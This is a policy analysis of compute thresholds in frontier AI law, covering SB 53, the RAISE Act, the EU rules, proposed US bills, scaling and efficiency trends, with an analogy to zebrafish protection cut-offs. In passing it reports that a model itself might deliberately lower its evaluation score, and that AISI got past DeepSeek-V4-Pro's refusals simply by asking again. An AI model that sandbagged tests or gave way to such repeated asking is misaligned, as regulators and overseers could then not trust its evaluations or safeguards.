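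On a plain reading, a firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The EU's rule, which makes a firm responsible once it uses a third of the original compute, is stricter if the original model was trained with fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million, much as SB 1047 had done, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also covered smaller models that had learned from a frontier model, if they cost more than $5 million to train. A developer counted as large once it had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

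Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adopts California's revenue test and definition of a frontier model. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

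Companies benefit from having the same definitions in both states. But in adopting them, New York gave up its rule on distillation, which would have covered some of the small but capable models that the EU's way of counting also leaves out.

### A small firm and a large one

Suppose two firms each train a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations and release it in California. The smaller firm has earned $40 million since its founding two years ago. The larger firm earned $8 billion last year and spends $4 billion a year on AI. Both are frontier developers under SB 53, but the law treats them very differently.

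| Under SB 53 | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on release, covering matters such as languages, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using the model internally | No | Yes |
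| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Give those staff an anonymous internal channel | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row is odd because the small firm has to publish its report and disclose incidents, but the section on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers. An employee can still sue the small firm for retaliation. If the firm keeps the model for its own use, it does not have to publish the basic report, because release triggers that duty.

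The amended New York law makes the same broad distinction between all frontier developers and large ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's rules, however, don't use revenue to classify models as having systemic risk, so both firms would start with the same duties for such models.

At Heim and Koessler's price, 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, more than three times what the small firm has ever earned, so only investors could pay for them. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. Under a revenue test, a laboratory like this counts as small, although it could easily afford to write a safety framework.

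The revenue test makes more sense for firms that train a large model once on a tight budget. In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a firm that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations may not be behind it. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in future, and that another law might then be needed.

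### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose basing regulation less on individual models and more on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they suggest a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. A company above that level would have duties covering its work as a whole, including security and internal use of models.

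One argument against applying the threshold to single training runs is that a single run is becoming a worse measure of a company's activity. A company could train five models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. None would count as a frontier model under California law, although the company would have used a total of 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Developers also improve models after training and combine several in one product, so it can be hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

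Another argument is that many of the risks come from how a company behaves. Poor security can let a thief copy every model on its servers, and a laboratory may rely on a new model for months before releasing it. It makes little sense to decide whether a company needs good security based on which of its models passed 10^26 operations.

A trigger based on spending would also produce misses and false alarms. A small company that finds a cheaper training method might build a dangerous model while spending far less than the threshold. A car maker might exceed the threshold by spending billions on self-driving software without building a general model. Companies would also argue about which salaries and buildings count as AI research, whereas a count of operations, though complicated, measures a single quantity.

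The developer's size is therefore a reasonable guide to how much compliance work it can manage and whether it needs company-wide security, but a poor guide to whether a particular model needs testing. California's combination is defensible because a small firm above 10^26 operations still has to report incidents, though spending would be a better second test than revenue. A developer-based trigger would be useless for assessing a model's moral status, because a model's capacity to suffer does not depend on its owner's finances.

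### The size tests before Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, starts with models above 10^26 operations, then adds duties based on the developer's finances over the previous 36 months. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

| Tier | Financial test | Main duties added |
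|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish a risk framework, pay for a yearly audit and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The large firm in the example would be in the top tier because it had revenue of $8 billion last year and, at its present rate, would spend $12 billion on AI over three years. The small firm would be in the bottom tier, and would stay there even if it spent $2 billion of its investors' money, because it must pass both financial tests to move up. Requiring only one of the tests would fix this, but would also bring in large companies that spend little on AI.

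The bill would create an under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but never lower them. The under secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithms and aim to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. These duties conflict with the ban on lowering the thresholds, because better algorithms are a reason to lower them. The ban protects small firms from surprises, but it would also prevent the under secretary from correcting a threshold that was set too high.

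The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu proposed in the House in July, sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It would apply to a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. The company would have to be able to shut the system down. Like the cost test in SB 1047, the $100 million threshold would cover fewer systems of a given size as computing became cheaper. Under this bill, though, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

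An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also used 10^26. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The rules and proposals give the power to change the numbers to quite different people:

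| Rule | Size test | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Commerce Secretary |
| SB 53 | 10^26, then revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26, then revenue | Legislature, unless it delegates the power |
| Risk Evaluation Act, bill | 10^26 | Energy Secretary, with Congress's approval |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | 10^26, then revenue and spending | Commerce under secretary, upwards only |
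| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Computing cost and revenue | Homeland Security Secretary, yearly |

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour keeping some measure of size, even if capability is what matters. New York has given a new office the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), but the 10^26 figure is in the statute itself.

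The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the statutes that the bill would override, so a national threshold could replace the two states' thresholds before either state revises its own.

### The June 2026 order and the export controls

Trump issued another order on the subject on 2 June 2026, which uses no measure of size. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly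 does not authorise a licensing system.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a benchmark of this kind is a sounder basis for review than Biden's order. The benchmark does measure something much closer to the danger. But a company can work out before training whether a model will pass 10^26 operations, and has no comparable way to predict the model's score on a secret test. The test also covers only hacking, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in other ways.

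Ten days later the government acted against two models already in use. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving an order to suspend access for anyone not a US national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic described the order as an export-control directive citing national security powers, and the government did not publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It reports that Amazon's account of a way around the models' safeguards apparently prompted the order, which was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

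The models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By then OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly treat the next request as voluntary. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power.

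The June action had one advantage over a compute threshold, in that officials could respond to a weakness found after release. A count of operations would not have revealed that weakness. But for Anthropic the order worked like an unannounced hard limit, and other developers could not tell what they would have to change to avoid the same treatment.

The FRONTIER Act would put emergency powers of this sort into law. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to give reasons for the order and, if the developer challenged it, defend it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The power would apply only to models above 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use it to suspend a dangerous model below that threshold.

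### The "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would ban AI systems based on their capabilities, prohibiting any that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no compute figure.

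The ban would extend to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six of these traits, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives examples, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A system with any one of the six would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

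Unlike a compute threshold, this would catch a small model with a dangerous ability. But some of the listed traits are already common. Language models can write convincing lies, so a literal reading of the deception trait could cover nearly all of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is another listed trait. Sanders and Casar might reply that the most advanced systems should stop, but a hard limit this broad would also stop many systems that pose no catastrophic risk, and Casar says the bill is not meant to pause all AI.

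Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. That would narrow the ban, but it would be hard to draft. The current wording of the trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice an earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A court would have to decide whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly", unless Congress put a number in the bill.

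## Whether training compute still tracks what a model can do

Every compute threshold assumes that models trained with more operations can do more. Heim and Koessler based their 2024 case for thresholds mainly on this link, though they admitted it was perhaps the most disputed part. They argued that a developer could not simply use less compute and get an equally capable model. They expected better methods to weaken the link gradually. Partly because developers know how much compute a model uses before training ends, they concluded compute was the best first filter available.

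### What a scaling law predicts

The link comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token in text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model was, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose A, B, α and β to fit the data. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term and leaves the other two unchanged. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the formula also gives the lowest loss a developer can expect from a given amount of compute.

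A lower loss usually means greater ability, but not in proportion. Researchers often predict test scores from loss using an S-shaped curve, which is flat at first, climbs steeply over a narrow range and then levels off. Suppose a model's success rate on some hacking tasks is under 1 percent at a loss of 1.95, 8 percent at 1.90 and 50 percent at 1.85. The first drop of 0.05 adds about 7 percentage points and the second adds 42. A developer who forecast the loss perfectly would still need to know where the curve starts to climb, which is hard to tell until some model begins to succeed.

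Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite some tests on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and others on which scores stop improving while the loss keeps falling. A scaling law is therefore a better guide to a model's average ability than to any one dangerous skill.

Even if we could perfectly forecast a model's abilities, we could not predict its harm from them alone, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less damage if companies fix them quickly.

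### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that first took C operations will take this many after t years:

C ÷ g^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. A threshold set at 10^25 would then be 27 times too high to catch it.

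Best estimates of g range from about 2.8 to 10. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3, but derives it from the falling price of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

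| g | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Close to the two older estimates | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 |

The table starts from an ability that first took 10^25 operations to train. Its last figure, 8 × 10^19, is not believable, because a single A100 chip at full speed could perform that many operations in three days, and nobody has trained anything like GPT-4 that way. The compute required might fall 50-fold in one year, or at that yearly rate for some abilities, but it can't have done so for all abilities for three years.

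The range is wide partly because companies keep their training compute secret, and partly because models soon score close to full marks on any one test, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. Ho also accepts the criticism that one of his earlier papers wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

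Models need less and less training compute to reach the same capability. Ho thinks much of this gain comes from better training data, and some from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. In one study he discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, using a single value of g will overstate how quickly small training runs can catch up. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below either threshold.

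### DeepSeek-V3 and its rivals

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what these gains look like in practice. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of what GPT-4 used. Epoch AI arrives at the same total for DeepSeek-V3. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and GPT-4 scores 126. The two models came out 21 months apart, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's score must have fallen by a factor of at least 2.9 a year.

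The next table takes eight well-known models from the same data. Epoch AI marks the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
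| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

A model's release date predicts its score here much better than its compute does. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out eleven months after GPT-4.5, used about a sixty-fifth of the compute, and scored 10 points higher. Comparing those two models would give a g above 65, while comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 gives 2.9. This helps explain why MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, arrives at a figure so far above the others.

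Eight models are too few to prove that compute has stopped mattering, and the scores of the top three are too close to rank with confidence. A developer who trains two models with the same methods and data will still usually get a better one from the larger run. But a fixed threshold applies to models from different years and companies, and compute is a poor guide to how their abilities compare.

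### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and, since late 2024, to reason through a problem at length before answering.

Post-training used to need very little compute, which is partly why Heim and Koessler left it out of the total. They accepted that it could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would, but thought it unlikely to match several generations of growth in compute.

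The new reasoning methods made post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that they let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. OpenAI faced strong competition and had little time to try the methods on its largest model, so it probably applied them to a smaller one, which became GPT-5.

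DeepSeek is a clearer example because it publishes more about its models. It made DeepSeek-R1 by training V3's base model to reason, which raised the total compute by only about 6 percent, but the index score rose by 7 points. R1 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the compute. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimates that a later version of R1 used 100 to 200 times less compute than GPT-4.5.

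If the estimates for OpenAI's models are right, GPT-4.5 was above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and GPT-5, the better model, was below it. Epoch AI also found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 operations, three times GPT-4's compute. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded most of these models, while the EU's would have covered them.

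This may have been temporary. Once post-training is a large part of training compute, tripling it will nearly triple the total, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but outsiders can't check the forecast without an official compute figure. Either way, the growth of post-training makes the EU's decision to count it look wiser than Heim and Koessler's advice to leave it out.

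### Spending compute on the answer

A user can also make a trained model do better by giving it more compute for each task. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best.

Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 percent of attempts, and a program can check whether each attack works. Making 50 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, without changing the model's parameters or training compute.

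Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens the whole approach of training thresholds. His rule of thumb is that multiplying inference compute by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its pre-training by 10^0.7, or five. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with:

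10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

The model would perform like one well above both thresholds without having crossed either. But this result is sensitive to the 0.7, which Ord takes from studies that suggest a range of 0.5 to 1. That range would put the answer anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28.

The main limit is that extra inference compute eventually stops helping. If the model in the example never found a working attack, 50 attempts would be no better than one. If nobody could check the attacks, the user would not know which one to keep. Inference compute therefore helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can quickly check the result. This is often true of hacking, but less so of designing a pathogen, which someone has to test in a laboratory. Ord doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, but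 adds that developers are quickly raising the point at which extra compute stops helping.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw such a plateau, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

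Even if Ord's argument is right, a dangerous task may not need a huge amount of compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so at about two operations per parameter, 100 million tokens take roughly 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the compute used to train it.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation saves compute because a small model learns more from each example, and needs fewer of them, when it trains on a larger model's outputs instead of ordinary text. Text gives only the word that came next, but the larger model's outputs can include the probability it assigned to each alternative.

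In an early case, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A regulator that left out the larger model's training, as the EU does, would count only that 3 percent for a model that was nearly as capable.

Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it is better at reproducing abilities than at creating new ones. It mostly helps lagging companies catch up or leading companies sell cheaper versions of their best models. A threshold that covered the teacher could still give the regulator early evidence of what the student model would later be able to do.

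The effects of efficiency, reasoning and distillation overlap, so multiplying them would count some gains twice. Ho's estimate of 10, for example, already includes post-training and reflects better training data, some of which came from other models.

### The models that cause most concern in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it started testing in 2023. Neither model's training compute is public. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, guesses that a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations is "probably Mythos 5". Mythos 5 is a later model, which the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw for a few weeks in June.

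The guess fits the general trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Three years of that growth from GPT-4's level gives about 2.6 × 10^27. Either estimate would be well above both thresholds even if it were several times too high, so the thresholds probably catch the most capable models now.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was the best at hacking of the open-weight models AISI tested (those whose parameters anyone can download). It matched closed models that were four to seven months older, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, because the models GLM-5.2 matched came before April's big jumps. In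 October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on hacking.

These followers are mostly near or below the EU's threshold, and far below the American one.

- DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. With 49 billion active parameters, that makes 9.7 × 10^24 operations.
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, or 4.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek found its base model comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, for less than half the compute.
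- GLM-5, an earlier version of GLM-5.2, has 40 billion active parameters (*GLM-5* (2026)). If GLM-5.2 has the same number, it would have needed about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

The compute figure for V4-Pro is only 3 percent below the EU's threshold, and it is incomplete. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to match them, and the figure includes neither step. The shortcut formula also omits the computation used to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. A full count could easily put V4-Pro above the threshold without the model being any more dangerous.

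The EU's threshold therefore does well if its purpose is to find models with new abilities, and badly if its purpose is to find every model with a given ability. The time it takes for an ability to slip below a threshold is:

t = log k ÷ log g

Here k is the training compute of the first model with that ability, divided by the threshold. For an ability that first appeared at ten times the threshold, t is 2.1 years if g is 3, and one year if g is 10. If an ability first appeared just above the threshold, models below the threshold can have it almost immediately.

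Whether this matters depends on how much danger is added by the models that catch up later. Regulators will already know roughly what these models can do, because the leading models did it first. The delay also gives defenders time to prepare, for instance by fixing security flaws that the leading models can find. This helps against hacking, but a few months would not be enough to prepare for an engineered pandemic.

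The followers also bring risks that the leading models do not, so an open follower may be more dangerous than the closed model it has caught up with. A company can monitor a closed model, block users or withdraw it, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. AISI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Models also keep shrinking. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any ability at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, in open models small enough for a personal computer.

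A review trigger based on something other than compute can still miss models. The White House's voluntary framework selects models by their hacking ability, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework does not cover open models so far.

### What the alternatives would cost

The simplest response is to keep compute as a first filter and accept that it will miss later models that match the leading ones with less compute. This requires almost no extra resources, and it is reasonable if regulators only need the filter to see what is coming. The threshold should then rise as the leading models grow, so that the filter stays close to them.

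To keep covering the same ability, a regulator has to lower the threshold instead, which soon becomes impractical. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. Three years later, a run at the lowered threshold would cost about $260,000 if g is 3, or $7,000 if g is 10. The rule would then cover university groups and possibly hobbyists. Even a modest cut brings in models that need no attention. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, but also Meta's Llama 3-70B from 2024, which scores lower than GPT-4.

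Another option is to count more of the compute used to produce a model. Including the teacher's compute would close the gap for distillation but bring back the practical problems that the EU's exclusion avoids. Ord suggests adding a second threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. The distinction was clear when only a few models could do that, but reasoning is now a standard part of post-training, so the second threshold would be little more than a general threshold of 10^24.

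Companies sometimes use "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods. A model trained with 10^25 operations and methods four times as efficient as an older model's would count as 4 × 10^25. But someone has to choose the test that defines "four times as efficient", and the developer learns the effective figure only after training. Reporting it would also reveal how far a company's methods had advanced, which is a trade secret. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

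Some developers may also keep a model below a threshold on purpose, and the total alone would not distinguish this from ordinary efficiency.

Capability tests directly measure what a model can do, and they are cheap to run. Ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at one of AISI's simulated networks would cost roughly $850 at list price, or about $85 each. Writing good tests and finding people who can interpret the results is more expensive. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers asked in the wrong way. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. Companies can choose tests that make their models look good, and a company, or even the model itself, may deliberately lower the score. Test results also come too late to guide what precautions a developer should take during training.

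These weaknesses are good reasons to keep the compute threshold alongside the tests, but not to test only the models above it. A regulator could require a short set of tests before any developer publishes the parameters of a model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations, and reserve the heavier duties for models that do well on them. More companies would have to do some work, but the tests would happen while the developer could still decide not to release the model. Testing an open model after its release, as AISI did, is easier to arrange because anyone can download it, but by then nobody can recall the copies.

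The last option is to regulate inference itself. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways of doing this, through monitoring, verification and enforcement. One of the simplest would make cloud companies check who their large customers are. Some commercial provider already runs the underlying technology for 15 of the 20, but this doesn't show that they would stop a determined opponent, and none of the 20 is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than asking a company about a single training run.

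These methods also depend on a company that runs the model for its users and cooperates with the regulator. Most of them do not cover someone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own machines, and that person can remove the model's built-in controls by training it further. Regulating inference would therefore add the most oversight to closed models, the largest of which the training thresholds already cover, and the least to the open models that follow them and fall below those thresholds.

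## Staying just under a threshold: evidence from animal research and business law

A developer whose model falls just below a compute threshold may have planned it that way, or may not have needed a larger run. Behaviour near two older thresholds is better documented. European law on animal experiments protects fish only after a certain stage of growth, and French labour law gives companies extra duties when they reach 50 employees.

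### Fish larvae and the fifth day

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) requires laboratories to get project approval before experimenting on protected animals and to keep suffering to a minimum. It covers fish larvae once they feed independently, and mammal fetuses from the last third of normal development. Both cut-offs are proxies for the animal's capacity to suffer, not for danger to people.

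A newly hatched zebrafish larva lives on its yolk. *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments*, a much-cited commentary, uses signs such as yolk consumption, feeding and swimming to determine when zebrafish become independent. It puts this point at 120 hours after fertilisation, when the yolk is running out and most larvae can hunt for the first time.

The Directive itself gives no number of days. *Zebrafish as an Integrative Model for Central Nervous System Research* traces the five-day figure to a 2020 European Commission decision on how countries report their statistics. Norecopa, Norway's centre for alternatives to animal experiments, calls day 5 common practice and says neither EU nor Norwegian law defines the moment more exactly.

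The number also depends on water temperature. *Zebrafish*, a set of housing recommendations, gives 120 hours for fish kept at 28.5°C. A larva kept at 25°C would need about 149 hours to reach the same stage, if the formula embryologists use to compare development at different temperatures still holds at that age.

For mammals, the European Union cited evidence that fetuses in the last third of development are at greater risk of pain and distress. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had recommended starting protection at this stage in 2005, adding that it could start earlier if scientists proved that younger fetuses suffer. In a 2017 opinion on farm animals, EFSA judged that fetuses in the last third almost certainly have the nervous structures needed for suffering but probably do not consciously perceive anything. The cut-off therefore looks cautious, at least for livestock.

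The fraction of pregnancy completed is easy to calculate but only a rough guide to how developed the brain is. Mice are born blind and helpless, while newborn guinea pigs can see and walk, so the last third of pregnancy covers quite different stages of brain growth in the two species.

The Directive closes one loophole. Its rules apply from the start to a procedure on a three-day-old larva if the laboratory keeps the animal alive past the cut-off and the procedure is likely to make it suffer later.

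### Experiments that end in time

Many laboratories openly plan zebrafish experiments around the five-day limit. *Caffeine-Cyclodextrin Complexes as Solids*, a chemistry paper, explains that its experiments needed no permit because the zebrafish embryos were younger than 120 hours. The team chose early stages to follow the "3Rs", the principle that researchers should replace, reduce and refine animal experiments. *Sulphonamide derivatives with a triazine core as novel inducers of apoptosis*, which tested possible brain cancer drugs, also kept every procedure within five days and cited the exemption.

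Whether the limit is given in days or hours matters, because biologists often call a larva "five days old" until it turns six. A laboratory that works "up to day 5" could therefore be using larvae well past 120 hours.

Standard tests can also build in the exemption. The usual embryo test for toxic chemicals lasts 96 hours and ends a day before protection starts. EURL ECVAM, the EU's reference laboratory for alternatives to animal testing, based its recommendation of the test on a validation study and a comparison of embryo results with results from older fish.

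Nobody knows how many experiments would have used protected fish without the exemption. According to *Pain management in zebrafish*, laboratories used more than half a million zebrafish in 2019, but official statistics generally leave out larvae that die before the cut-off. The ethics statements show that researchers know about the exemption and use it, but not how much it changed their plans.

### What younger larvae can do

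Zebrafish react to touch long before day 5. In 1998 Louis Saint-Amant and Pierre Drapeau reported that embryos coil when touched from about 21 hours after fertilisation, and swim from about 27 hours. These reactions are weak evidence of pain, because a simple circuit can produce them. *Zebrafish as an Integrative Model* accepts that larvae withdraw from stimuli before day 5, but argues that they are unlikely to feel any emotion while the forebrain is immature. This argument will be less convincing to people who think a midbrain is enough for sentience.

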